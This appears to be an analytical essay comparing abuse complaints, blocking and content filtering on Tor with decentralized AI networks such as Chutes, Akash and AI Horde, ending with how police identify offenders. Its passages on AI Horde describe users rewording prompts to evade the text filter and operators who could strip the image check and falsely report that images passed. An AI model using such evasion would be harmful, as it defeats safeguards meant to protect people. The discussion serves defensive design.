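Many website owners block Tor instead of complaining. All users of an exit share its IP address, so a block aimed at one attacker also affects everyone else using that exit.

*Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) reports the first large measurement of Tor blocking. The researchers tried to connect to almost every address on the older, IPv4 part of the internet, both through Tor exits and from ordinary machines. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary connections refused those from Tor. The researchers also requested the home pages of the 1,000 most visited websites and found that 3.67% blocked Tor users. Some sites had chosen to block Tor, while others used software that blocked a particular exit in response to abuse from it.

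A year later, Singh and colleagues found much more blocking. They opened the 500 most visited sites in a real browser through 110 exits and compared screenshots with those from a university connection. In 20% of attempts, the Tor user was either blocked or had to do something extra, such as solve a CAPTCHA. On the 62 sites where they could test logging in, the rate of blocking or extra steps rose from 17% for the home page to nearly 25% after a login attempt.

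The fivefold rise in measured blocking within a year may partly reflect a change in method. Khattak and colleagues used a simple program that many sites would have recognised as a robot, and it could not detect a refusal sent as a normal page. When Singh and colleagues ran both methods on the same day, the older one missed many of the blocks.

Commercial blocklists, which websites use to decide whom to block, explain some of this treatment. In February 2017, 88% of Tor exits were on at least one list that adds addresses in response to abuse, compared with 69% of one commercial virtual private network's addresses and 0.3% of a large university's. Six of the 84 lists that included Tor addresses added them as a matter of policy, so even an operator whose exit carries no abuse can't avoid those lists. When Singh and colleagues started their ten exits on previously unlisted addresses, at least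 one list had included all ten within three hours.

The most recent systematic count of websites that treat Tor users worse appears to be a 2021 student project, Pingle and Roos's *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*. The study tested the 1,000 most visited sites through four Dutch exits and compared the results with a home connection in the Netherlands. 25.8% of the sites treated Tor users worse on the home page, and 31.7% did so on the home page or one of three further pages. Online shops and financial sites were the most likely to do this.

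Pingle and Roos conclude that blocking had increased since 2017, which is plausible but hard to confirm. They counted a site only if it discriminated against all four exits, whereas Singh and colleagues counted individual page loads. The stricter rule should have lowered their result. But website operators tend to trust home connections more than university ones, so comparing Tor with a home connection could have made it look worse.

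Operators' reports from 2026 suggest that the problem persists and affects even relays that never contact websites. Marco (2026) wrote that Italian public services are often unreachable from the address of a non-exit relay. In the discussion *Banned by Spamhaus and AWS* (2026), an operator with a fixed address on a home fibre line reported that Spamhaus, a widely used blocklist, had started listing the address in May, although the relay's traffic had been steady for years. A GPU owner whose worker opens web pages could also have their address blocked, and the rest of the household would then struggle to use ordinary websites.

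### The dispute with Cloudflare

Cloudflare protects many websites from attacks, so its decisions affect Tor users across much of the web. In March 2016 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were "per se malicious". He meant automated requests intended to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as spam, password guessing and searches for security holes.

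Prince explained that Cloudflare gives every IP address a threat score based on the requests it sends. A person can normally offset a bad score if their browser has a good record on other sites. Tor's browser prevents websites from building such a record, and Prince did not want to undermine that by tracking people, so Cloudflare showed Tor users CAPTCHAs. He added that many more Cloudflare customers had chosen to block Tor addresses than to allow them.

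The Tor Project replied two days later in *The Trouble with CloudFlare*. It suspected that Cloudflare had counted all traffic from an address as malicious if the address had ever sent spam, and asked Cloudflare to explain its method. It pointed to research showing that Cloudflare blocked at least 80% of Tor's addresses and kept blocking them long after the abuse. It also cited Cloudflare's competitor Akamai, which had found that visitors from Tor were about as likely to buy something as other visitors.

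Both sides could be right, because Cloudflare counted requests and the Tor Project was concerned about people. If 99 people each make 50 requests and one malicious program makes 80,000, about 94% of the requests are malicious but 99% of the users are innocent. Akamai's figures fit this explanation. Its report found that Tor users were as likely to buy things as other users, but according to Singh and colleagues, it also found that a request from a Tor address was 30 times more likely to be an attack.

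Other companies' estimates were well below Cloudflare's 94%. Distil Networks, for example, classed 48% of requests from Tor as malicious, compared with 38% of other requests, according to Singh and colleagues. The companies were protecting different websites and may have defined "malicious" differently, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for Tor as a whole. Without more detail on Cloudflare's method, its 94% figure is best treated as a claim about its own customers in 2016.

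Cloudflare later found a way to separate Tor users from one another without identifying them, which Sayrafi explained in *Introducing the Cloudflare Onion Service* (2018). When someone visits a Cloudflare site with Tor's browser, the site sends the browser an onion address where it can also be reached. The browser then opens a new path that stays inside Tor and has its own temporary number. If a program sends abusive traffic over that path, Cloudflare can cut it off without disconnecting anyone else. The attacker can open another path, but each one takes some time and computing power.

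This also helps exit operators, because their addresses no longer appear in the website's log after the browser switches to the onion address. AI gateways can separate users more easily, because most already give each customer an account or a key.

### The false complaints of 2024

On 20 October 2024, somebody began using abuse complaints to attack Tor, according to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). Hosts received complaints that Tor's directory authorities were scanning other people's machines, and later complaints about ordinary relays. Most of these relays were not exits, so they should never have contacted the machines in question.

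The attacker sent connection requests to machines all over the internet, with a Tor relay's address forged as the sender. This was possible because some networks let their customers put any sender address on a packet of data. The replies went to the relay, so the attacker could not complete a connection or learn anything from the scan. But the targets' logs showed an attempted connection from the relay, and their security software sent complaints to the relay's host.

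Bourdon worked this out after Hetzner forwarded the report to him on 29 October. He spent an hour or two searching his server for malicious software and found none. He then noticed that machines he had never contacted were sending his server refusals, as if it had tried to connect to them. The same thing was happening to his two other relays, one at home and one in Japan. *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (Enkidu-6, 2024) describes another operator's 11 addresses at Hetzner, of which only the three running relays had received complaints. The attacker was evidently choosing Tor addresses on purpose.

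Many of the complaints came from one security company that emailed the owner of every address it saw, without checking whether the address was genuine. In *A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024), Bourdon asked hosts to treat the company's emails as spam. Corallo replied that hosts receive so many worthless automated reports that they can't investigate them properly. He discarded reports from any sender that didn't answer questions, which let him deal with the real ones.

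With help from the security company GreyNoise, the Tor community traced the packets to their source, which was shut down on 7 November. The attack took only a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect users. But some operators still had to get their accounts back, and some hosts were still blocking the directory authorities. The Tor Project did not name the attacker. The motive is unconfirmed, but most of those involved thought the aim was to get relays blocked or closed.

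The damage was small partly because operators shared information quickly and some hosts listened to them. Bourdon praised the staff who handled complaints at Hetzner and Linode. The attack took few resources, did not require breaking into a server, and would work against almost any server. The people who complained were honest, and their logs did contain the relay's address. If a host closes servers after a fixed number of complaints, an attacker can easily get any of its servers closed.

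Tor's public list of relays also gave the attacker a list of targets. An AI network would be safer from this kind of attack if it answered individual queries about its workers' addresses instead of publishing them all.

Relay operators were still receiving mistaken reports in 2026. Hetzner sent several to Kujau (2026) because its software had apparently mistaken his relay's normal connections to other relays for a scan. Unlike the packets of 2024, this traffic was real but harmless. Kujau feared losing his cheap account and temporarily blocked traffic to two other groups' relays, which made his relay less useful to Tor. Another operator, Ralph Seichter, told him this was unnecessary. For more than a year, Seichter had checked each report against Tor's list of relays and told Hetzner that the traffic was routine, and Hetzner had accepted the explanation every time.

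Official complaints can be wrong too. FlokiNET's *A takedown notice, a dead server, and a Hans Zimmer bass solo* describes a notice that the hosting company received from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office in May 2025. The notice reported child abuse images on one of FlokiNET's servers, but the links led to an interview with the composer Hans Zimmer and a song by Plácido Domingo. FlokiNET asked for an explanation within hours, but the police withdrew the notice only after a journalist contacted them. The case did not involve Tor, and FlokiNET is inconsistent about how long the server had already been offline. FlokiNET says a host has 24 hours to act on such a notice, and this pressure may lead a host to remove material before checking whether the complaint is correct.

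### Complaints to Chutes

Someone harmed by an AI model's answer usually has no IP address to look up, so the complaint has to start another way. In its November 2026 terms, the Delaware company behind Chutes asks people to email its support address with the subject line "Abuse Report". The email should describe the content, the reason for the report and, if they know it, the account or model involved. Copyright notices go to a separate legal address.

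Chutes reviews reports that it considers "reasonably substantiated". It can remove content, restrict a model, suspend a customer's key or close the account. It promises to act against repeat violators but doesn't specify how many violations that takes. It also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports. The terms set no deadline for a reply.

Unlike a Tor operator, Chutes can block a particular customer, but it must first identify them. A victim who receives a threat may not know that a model wrote it, let alone which network ran the model. If the customer used Chutes' end-to-end encryption, the company's gateway could not read the conversation, so Chutes may be unable to confirm the complaint from its own records.

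Complaints also reveal only some abuse. Chutes does not monitor all use or review prompts and answers in advance, and it says it has no duty to. A person who asks for instructions for a crime and gets them has no reason to complain. The complaint system works best when an answer reaches someone else who recognises where it came from.

Many people may use Chutes through another company's app, which sends all their requests with one key. If Chutes suspends the key because of one abuser, every user of the app loses access, much as everyone using a Tor exit loses access to a website that blocks it. To avoid this, Chutes requires app makers to act promptly when it tells them about an abuser, including by cutting that person off. App makers would find that difficult if they kept no record of which user sent which request.

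Chutes also depends on the tolerance of the outside companies that run some of its models, as exit operators depend on that of their hosts. If one of these companies demands it or sends a credible notice of misuse, Chutes can suspend a customer's access to those models immediately and without warning, but it promises only a review when an ordinary victim complains.

A customer who loses an account because of a false report has few clear options. Chutes offers human review of decisions about sanctions and export controls, but describes no similar appeal for suspensions over abuse. The customer could use the general dispute procedure, which begins with a written notice and 30 days of negotiation and can end in arbitration, but few people would go through that for a small subscription.

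The terms include no figures on complaints and no commitment to publish any, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well the process works. Tor has no central count either, and the figures from 2017 exist only because four operators gave researchers access to their mailboxes. Chutes could produce a count far more easily, because all its reports go to one company. Useful figures would include how many reports Chutes received, how many it acted on and how long it took. Chutes could also send its copyright notices to Lumen, as EFF advises relay operators to do.

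### Complaints about machines on Akash

On Akash, where people rent whole machines, the complaint process is closer to Tor's. If a renter uses a machine to attack a website, the website's log contains the machine's address. The complaint goes to the machine's internet provider and then to its owner. Unlike an exit operator, the owner has a particular customer and can end that customer's rental.

Akash's community has been discussing better tools for owners for four years. Its content moderation working group first met on 22 December 2022 and planned to meet every two weeks. The group's first goal was to agree on what problem it was trying to solve. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* page lists only five meetings, the last on 28 February 2023.

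In December 2024, *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed a more concrete plan, a shared database of applications known to be offensive in different regions. Owners could adapt the database to their own rules, and software would check new rentals against it. In July 2026, a year after the proposal's last update, Akash still listed it as a draft, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Unless work has sped up since then, Akash seems unlikely to meet that date.

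The tools would let owners turn away some unwanted customers before anyone complains. Murty says the aim is to protect owners and their brands, and his summary includes no way for victims to report abuse or for owners to warn one another about a renter. A renter who loses one machine over a complaint could try to rent another from an owner who doesn't know about it.

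## Can a network refuse some uses?

Both Tor and decentralized AI networks can refuse some uses. A Tor relay can refuse traffic based on its destination, without knowing what the traffic contains. An AI gateway or worker can usually read the request, so it can also refuse based on content. AI Horde, for example, refuses requests for sexual images of children.

### What a Tor operator can refuse

Operators write their exit policy as a list of rules that accept or reject connections by internet address and port. A port is a number that identifies the service a connection is for. Encrypted websites normally use port 443, unencrypted ones port 80, and mail servers port 25.

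The default policy, listed in the Tor Project's *Which ports are allowed by default on Tor exit relays?*, rejects private addresses, such as those of other devices on the operator's network. It also rejects port 25, which is used for mail, the ports for the discussion system Usenet and for Windows file sharing, and several ranges that other file-sharing programs use. It accepts everything else. According to the Tor Project, the policy blocks these ports because services such as mail attract abuse and because file sharing is more than the network can carry.

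Operators who want fewer complaints can switch to the stricter Reduced Exit Policy. According to an operator in the mailing-list discussion *"Very Safe" Exit Policy*, it blocks the ports that file-sharing programs have traditionally used. Another operator, in *Understanding Reduced Exit Policies..?*, thought it reasonable to start with this policy and block more ports as complaints arrive. An operator can also write `reject *:*`, which refuses all traffic to outside websites, so the machine relays traffic only inside Tor. EFF suggests running a middle relay or a bridge to anyone unwilling to accept the legal risk of an exit.

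Tor publishes each exit's policy, and users' programs choose an exit that accepts the destination they want. A refusal therefore protects the operator but rarely stops the user. Operators have to declare what they refuse. A hidden block looks to users like a broken website, and in *New month, new TOR exit servers, need ELI5 pls*, a discussion started by Koch (2016), another operator warned that an exit that secretly blocks traffic its policy accepts may be marked as a bad exit.

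Narrow policies have drawbacks for everyone else. In 2018 John Ricketts, an exit operator, considered allowing only three ports. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, replied that if too many fast exits did this, Tor would become slower for every other service. Users would also have fewer possible exits, which could make them easier to trace. But he told Ricketts to go ahead if the alternative was closing the exit.

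It is doubtful how much operators gain from stricter exit policies. Singh and colleagues found that stricter policies made no difference to complaints, and a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, suggests why. The strictest policy they tested also closed the ports for remote logins and a chat system, but 98.88% of the connections through those exits were ordinary web traffic, which the policy still allowed. In *Extreme Exit Policy*, Bulger (2018) reported that the complaints he received stopped when he closed port 80, a web port, to nearly all destinations, and began again when he reopened part of it. The two results are compatible because the policies in the study left that port open.

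The Italian group Osservatorio Nessuno, by contrast, now blocks only port 25 on the relays it hosts itself (*Updating Exit Policy and Contact Info for our (exit) relays*, 2025). It sees port blocking as a way to reduce useless automated complaints, not as a security measure, and thinks the legitimate uses of remote login outweigh its abuse for password guessing. It had kept stricter policies on rented servers to stay on good terms with the hosting companies.

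A port or an address reveals little about what somebody intends to do. ImperialViolet's *Why application level filtering in Tor is bad* (2005) gives the example of spammers who used Tor to post to Usenet through Google Groups. An exit could refuse to connect to Google Groups, but then nobody could read it through that exit either, and the list of abused websites would keep growing. The author had once suggested that exits examine outgoing requests and stop only the harmful ones. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so an exit could no longer do this. In *Question regarding ethical torrent blocking*, a 2018 discussion, an operator who wanted to stop game piracy without blocking lawful file sharing was similarly advised to use the exit policy and not inspect the traffic.

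### Should Tor block chosen onion services?

Exit policies have no effect on onion services, because traffic to them never leaves Tor. Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, complains in The Guardian's *Privacy at a cost* (2025) that volunteers who run a relay cannot opt out of the trade in child abuse images. Operators can refuse to carry exit traffic, but Levine is right about onion services, because the operator of a middle relay cannot tell which service a user is reaching through it.

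The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* reports that since 2017 the charity's search software has found 44,336 onion services that hosted child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with about 2.85 million images and videos between them. One site can use many addresses, so the number of separate sites may be lower. The charity told The Guardian that it had sent the Tor Project more than 19,000 notices and that the organisation had not acted on them.

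The Tor Project replies to requests to block certain uses that it does not host onion services and cannot find out who owns them or where they are. Its *Why don't you prevent bad people from doing bad things* adds that a way to block certain people would amount to a backdoor, which repressive governments could use against the activists, journalists and abuse survivors who rely on Tor.

The first argument explains why the Tor Project can't take a site down, but not why Tor has to help visitors find it. To reach a service, visitors need a signed document that they get from Tor's relays. The directory authorities could distribute a block list, and the software could make relays withhold the documents of the services on it. Relays don't see the .onion address itself, but anyone who knows an address can calculate the label its document carries on a given day. The Canadian charity is therefore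 probably right that the obstacle is not technical.

The benefit of a block list is less clear. A contributor to the Tor forum discussion *Report an illegal onion website* notes that the owner of a blocked site can get a new address. A large forum would still lose some members each time it changed address, but the list would always need new entries. Somebody would also have to check each entry. Most relay operators could not lawfully look at the material, so they would have to trust whoever compiled the list.

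The greater danger is that governments would demand additions to the block list. Once relays could block one site, a court could order them to block a newspaper's page for anonymous tips. A block list would not reveal anyone's identity, so "backdoor" is a loose word for it, but the Tor Project's worry about censorship is well founded.

Juha Nurmi, a security researcher at Tampere University in Finland, suggested to The Guardian that Tor could require key holders in several countries to agree before it filtered a site. Tor's directory authorities already vote on relays in much the same way. Requiring agreement across countries would make it harder for one government to force a decision, though all the current authorities are in North America and Europe, where governments might apply pressure together. Nurmi acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to moderate content on this scale.

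Levine and Lynn (2020), in *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists*, proposed the simpler remedy of ending onion services while keeping Tor Browser, the program that lets people visit ordinary websites anonymously. Dissidents could publish on an ordinary server in a freer country, and sources could reach a newspaper's normal website through Tor. Levine and Lynn also argue that onion services give dissidents a false sense of security, because a wealthy government can afford to locate them.

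Levine and Lynn's proposal would work better for readers than for publishers. A company that hosts a dissident's website can give in to pressure, and it may know who the customer is. Sources would depend on websites that accept visitors from Tor, and many websites do not. But many people who use onion services could manage without them, and Levine and Lynn are right to ask whether the remaining benefit justifies the harm.

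Estimates of that harm depend on what researchers count. Levine and Lynn cite a study that found 83% of traffic to onion services went to child abuse sites. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) cites another that found such material on a fifth of onion sites. Neither figure gives the share of users who are offenders, because traffic can include visits by police and automated search programs, and the second study counted sites, not users.

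Barker and colleagues, who work for the Canadian charity, also want the Tor Project to stop developing onion services, or at least to add safeguards. Yet their research suggests that refusal can also work at ordinary file-hosting websites, which can delete files and refuse anonymous uploads. Offenders on the 15 Tor forums they studied mostly shared links to files on these sites. The charity has found 29.9 million confirmed or suspected abuse files shared this way, ten times as many as on onion services themselves. When the French company Free limited uploads to its own registered internet customers in 2021, offenders lost interest in its service. The charity maintains that distribution on this scale would be impossible without the forums, so it would not accept action by file hosts as a substitute for action by the Tor Project.

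### How AI Horde filters images

AI Horde's founder, who writes as dbzer0, forbade sexual images of children from the start and left almost everything else to the volunteers. His 2023 blog post, *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, describes how he enforced the ban.

AI Horde's gateway screens the text of every request for signs that the user wants a forbidden image. Operators can add words that their workers will refuse or censor. AI Horde also blocks virtual private networks (VPNs), which would hide a user's internet address from the gateway. Its current glossary lists exceptions, including users with special permission and "trusted" operators, who have run a worker for at least a week and completed a substantial amount of work. Blocking VPNs makes misuse easier to trace but also reduces everyone else's privacy.

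Users kept looking for ways around the text filter, and dbzer0 kept extending it. He came to think he could not keep up, because far more prompts can produce the same kind of image than a list of patterns can cover. So he added a check on the images themselves, which runs on each worker.

The check uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a word describes a picture. It tests each picture against words that suggest a child and words that suggest sexual content. If a picture scores above the threshold for both, the worker censors it. AI Horde allows pictures that score highly for only one, such as a child's birthday party or adult pornography.

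The thresholds can change. Most words score between 0.13 and 0.22. If the wording of the request is suspicious, the check adds 0.05 to the score for a child, which is enough to push a borderline picture over the threshold but not one with a low score. dbzer0 also relaxed the check after it repeatedly censored lawful pictures of pregnant women.

This catches images that the text filter would miss, whatever language the prompt is in. But it works only after the worker has made the image, so a forbidden image will have existed on the operator's machine, if only briefly. Preventing that requires checking the request before the image is made.

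In dbzer0's own tests, the check was fairly accurate. Its few mistakes were mainly with anime, in which adult women often look young, but he gave no error rate. The published code, Haidra-Org's *horde-safety*, now offers an optional second model that improves results for anime. AI Horde's FAQ still listed both the text filter and the image check in March 2026. By default, a newer AI Horde programming toolkit would also censor violence, hate speech, self-harm and all sexual content, but the public network does not necessarily apply those defaults.

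### The reason for the ban, and the objections

The main reason dbzer0 gave was legal risk. He was unsure whether generating such images for private use was illegal everywhere, and chose to be cautious. Volunteers could be in serious trouble if someone found a realistic image on their machine, and so could the people who run AI Horde's servers. He called this an "existential risk".

One reader objected that generated images harm no child and might replace the trade in real ones, but cited no study. dbzer0 replied that the benefits were dubious and that, regardless, the volunteers did not want to generate such images on their hardware.

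The reader then suggested letting each operator decide and sending refused requests to willing operators. This is a better objection, since AI Horde lets operators decide most other things. But dbzer0 had already pointed out that the images would also pass through AI Horde's servers, and a willing operator cannot accept that risk for the people who run those servers.

The same reader complained that the filter blocks drawings, arguing that US law forbids only realistic images. But US obscenity law can apply to drawings too. Still, the filter probably does block some lawful pictures, and dbzer0 did not dispute that. He told the reader that AI Horde is free software and that anyone who disagrees can run an uncensored copy.

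The demand he was trying to keep out is real. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). These figures do not show which tools produced the material.

### How many lawful images would a filter block?

Even a filter that is rarely wrong can block far more lawful images than forbidden ones, if forbidden ones are rare. AI Horde generated about 12 million images a month in spring 2023, according to dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*.

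Suppose one image in 10,000 is forbidden, or 1,200 a month. If the filter catches 95% of them, it blocks 1,140. It also blocks some lawful images by mistake, and how many depends on its false-positive rate, the share of lawful images it blocks.

| False-positive rate | Lawful images blocked each month | Share of all blocked images that are lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 120,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | About 12,000 | 91% |
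| 0.01% | About 1,200 | 51% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks 1 in every 1,000 lawful images, yet 10 of every 11 images it blocks are lawful. If the network uses two filters and blocks whatever either one rejects, it gets the false positives of both.

AI Horde's check is more likely to wrongly censor lawful adult pornography, which already meets one of its two conditions, than a picture of a landscape, which is unlikely to meet either. An operator who commented on dbzer0's post used AI Horde for pictures of middle-aged women, and the check had censored one out of dozens. He was considering taking his worker offline because he disliked the idea of a record linking his name to child abuse images.

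A network's response to a match therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. Wrongly censoring an image wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Closing an account or calling the police after a single match would, in this example, mostly harm innocent people. Repeated matches on one account are much stronger evidence. AI Horde's workers report to the gateway when they reject an image because of a match, so the gateway could check for repeated matches without punishing anyone for a single one.

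### Where could an AI network refuse?

A network can put a filter in its gateway, on its workers, or in the client (the program on the user's device). It can also limit which models workers may offer.

| Place | What it needs to see | How it can fail | Where a refused user can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The request, and the answer if it checks answers | It misses unfamiliar wording and can't read encrypted requests | Another gateway |
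| Worker | The request or the answer | The operator can remove the filter | Another worker |
| Model list | Only which model the worker runs | A permitted model can still produce forbidden content | A network with a longer list |
| Client | The request or the answer, on the user's device | The user can turn it off | A different client |

#### The gateway

The gateway is the only one of these places where a network can both refuse a request and close the account that sent it. The gateway can also update its filter for everyone at once, though a bad update would affect everyone too. Centralized services have used similar filters. In 2023 Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures, began blocking requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. AI Horde's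 filter also blocks requests based on a combination of terms.

This works less well for text. A forbidden picture is recognisable as one, but a program that tests passwords looks the same whether its user owns the server or is attacking it. A gateway that refuses all requests for such programs will turn away security staff as well as criminals, much as a Tor exit that closes a port blocks everyone who uses that port.

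#### The worker

A check that runs on the worker protects an operator who does not trust the gateway's filter or who wants stricter rules. Whoever runs the gateway has to trust the operator, because anyone who can edit the software can delete the check and report that every image passed. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the approved software can check a prompt that the operator can't read. Checking is harder on a Petals worker, which receives only the model's intermediate values. On a network that audits its workers, a refusal might also look like a failure to do the job.

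#### The model list

A model list is the closest match to an exit policy. Users can read it in advance, and nobody has to inspect their requests to enforce it. The AI Horde list for images includes a digital fingerprint of each permitted file, and only operators with special permission may offer anything else. The list for text is weaker because operators may run unlisted models, though they earn far fewer points for doing so. A list can keep out a model that somebody has retrained to make abuse images, but it cannot stop a user from asking an ordinary model for something forbidden.

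#### The client

A client-side filter reveals nothing to the network, but it works only for people who want it. *Tor Child Abuse Block* (serv-inc, 2022) offers a browser extension that blocks onion services on a list from the search engine Ahmia. The extension had 42 users. Filters in apps are more useful when the app's maker runs them on its own server, where users can't switch them off, but an open network can't count on app makers to do this. dbzer0 writes in *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?* that an open service cannot control who uses it without giving up its openness or taking on an unmanageable amount of moderation.

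### Running the model alone, or starting a copy

A network's filters can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it at home. The main obstacle is hardware. Many image models run on an ordinary gaming computer, so a refusal by AI Horde does little to stop someone who owns one. The largest language models need equipment that few people own, which makes a refusal harder to get around. Even then, the user could rent a machine on a market such as Akash and install the model there.

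Starting an unfiltered network takes more than copying the software. Each AI Horde has its own users, workers and points, so a new one starts with no workers. Its founder would have to find volunteers willing to accept the legal risk that the original's volunteers refused. According to AI Horde's glossary, the official network was the only public one, though that may be out of date.

AI Power Grid seems to have started from a copy of AI Horde's software, since its website still contains AI Horde's text. Its rules are much stricter than AI Horde's, and its *Use and Privacy Policy* forbids pornography, graphic violence, hate speech and misinformation, among many other things. A written ban does not prove that the network's filters work, but people who copy a network's software and disagree with its rules may make them stricter rather than looser.

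Tor's users can't leave as easily as AI Horde's. A person can run an AI model alone, but Tor makes users anonymous by hiding each one among all the others. A breakaway Tor network would need its own relays and would protect its first few users poorly. If Tor blocked an onion service, the block would therefore be harder to escape than AI Horde's filter, and a mistaken or politically motivated block would do more damage.

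## How are offenders on these networks identified?

Police usually identify people who commit crimes through Tor without attacking the network itself. They watch a suspect post parcels, follow a payment, question an accomplice or find a mistake on a server. Attacks on the network are rare, but one can expose many people at once, including some who have done nothing wrong. On an AI network, investigators might not need such an attack, because a gateway can hold records that no Tor relay has.

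### What usually gives people away

*Onion Services in the Wild* (Tippe and Tippe, 2024) examines documents from 136 US criminal cases involving Tor, filed between 2011 and 2023. For each case, it records every method investigators used and, where the documents reveal it, the lead that first connected the crime to a person.

| Method | Cases in which police used it | Cases in which it identified the suspect |
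|---|---|---|
| Watching people in person | 58.8% | 19.9% |
| Malware | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Information from an accomplice | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| Badly configured servers | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Metadata, such as addresses in a log | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| Undercover contact | 66.2% | 4.4% |
| Tracing cryptocurrency | 26.5% | 4.4% |
| Attacks on Tor itself | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Police identified suspects through malware, badly configured servers or attacks on Tor in 30 of the 136 cases. Undercover work was far more common, but it mostly produced evidence against people police identified in other ways.

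The best method depends on the crime. Drug sellers have to mail their goods, so police can watch post offices and check parcels for fingerprints. None of the 63 drug sellers' cases involved a technical attack. Investigators also looked up the public encryption key that a suspect used online, found an email address registered with it, and searched social media for that address, where they found a Facebook account. People who run onion services have to configure a server, and in six of 16 cases investigators identified the operators through configuration mistakes.

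These figures probably understate how often secret methods are used. Tippe and Tippe found their cases through Justice Department press releases and dropped 48 because the documents revealed too little. They also limited the number of search results about drugs, so the percentages don't describe all Tor prosecutions. Still, the low figure for attacks on Tor is credible, since all three cases came from the same attack.

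### Customers of closed markets

The largest recent operations relied heavily on ordinary leads. In May 2025, police in ten countries announced 270 arrests in Operation RapTor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*, police identified the suspects using intelligence from earlier takedowns of drug markets, including Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia and Kingdom.

Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, targeted former buyers and sellers on the same four markets and Archetyp. Police in 14 countries made 354 arrests, 132 of them in the United States (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). All five markets were already offline, but their users could still be traced, and Europol's analysts followed their cryptocurrency payments. Some leads began with victims. For example, the FBI traced two suspected overdose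 deaths in Ohio to a seller in North Carolina (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*).

Operation Alice, in March 2026, caught people who had tried to buy child sexual abuse material from fraudulent sites on Tor. One man had run more than 373,000 onion addresses over five years, over 90,000 of which advertised such material. Riehle, in *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform*, explains that customers registered with an email address and paid in Bitcoin, but never received the material. Police identified 440 customers and were still investigating more than 100, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Alice Takes Down 370,000+ Dark Web Sites*. Tor hid the customers' IP addresses, but it could not hide their payments or the email addresses they gave the site.

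Arrests on this scale have not ended the trade. Zorz notes that Europol's 2026 assessment describes criminals moving quickly to new markets when old ones close.

### Malware on a seized site

Visitors to a free site may leave no payments for police to trace. The FBI faced this problem with Playpen, an onion service where people shared child abuse images. A foreign police agency gave the FBI an IP address that seemed to belong to the site, and the FBI confirmed that it did. A correctly configured onion service would not have revealed its IP address. The administrator had also logged in from an IP address that police could trace. Investigators used hosting and payment records, a driver's licence database and surveillance of suspects' homes to complete the identification.

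After arresting the administrator, the FBI kept Playpen running on its own server in Virginia for about two weeks in early 2015. It added malware, which it calls a "network investigative technique", that made visitors' computers send their real IP addresses to the FBI. According to the FBI, by 2017 the investigation had led to at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, and investigators had identified or rescued 55 abused American children.

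The FBI had used malware in investigations since at least 2002, according to ACLU (2017), a guide for defence lawyers. The Playpen investigation was legally contentious because it used one warrant for visitors all over the country. A magistrate judge in Virginia signed the warrant, and the rules at the time mostly limited such judges to searches in their own districts. Some trial courts therefore threw out the evidence. Appeals courts generally let it in, often under the "good faith" exception, which allows evidence from an invalid warrant if police reasonably believed it was valid. In December 2016, a change to the federal rules let magistrate judges approve remote searches of computers whose location is hidden.

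Some judges thought the FBI hadn't needed a warrant at all. In Edward Matish's case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2016) took that view of collecting IP addresses and refused to exclude the evidence. This seems too generous to the government, because although other people may know an IP address, the FBI collected these by running code on computers in people's homes.

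Defendants also wanted to inspect the malware, to check that it had worked as the FBI claimed and had not altered anything on their machines. In *United States v. Michaud*, the judge excluded the evidence because the government would not let the defence see the code, even in confidence. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2017 rather than reveal the code. No defendant in Tippe and Tippe's study won an acquittal with this kind of technical challenge, though the sample is skewed towards successful prosecutions.

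### The Carnegie Mellon attack

In all three cases where an attack on Tor identified the suspect, the attack came from the same group of about 115 relays. They joined the network on 30 January 2014, and the Tor Project removed them on 4 July. The relays carried out a Sybil attack, which means running many nodes that pose as independent to gain influence over a network. They also exploited a flaw in Tor's software. Roger Dingledine explained the flaw in *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014).

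A user's program has to fetch an onion service's signed document from one of Tor's relays before it can connect to the service. If the request went to one of the attackers' relays, that relay sent the service's name back along the path, encoded as a pattern of two kinds of data packet. If the attackers also ran the user's guard relay, they could read the pattern there and learn both the user's IP address and the service's name. The same method could reveal an onion service's location when its server uploaded the document.

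The attackers could not see which pages people read, or whether someone who looked up a service went on to visit it. But their relays made up about 6.4% of Tor's guard capacity, and users' programs changed guards from time to time, so over five months the relays became guards for a significant share of users. The Tor Project told everyone who had used or run an onion service from early February to 4 July to assume the attack had affected them. It also released an update that fixed the flaw.

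#### The subpoena

In February 2016, a court order confirmed that the relays belonged to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Department of Defense had funded the institute's research on Tor, and the FBI had obtained the results with a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge to find probable cause.

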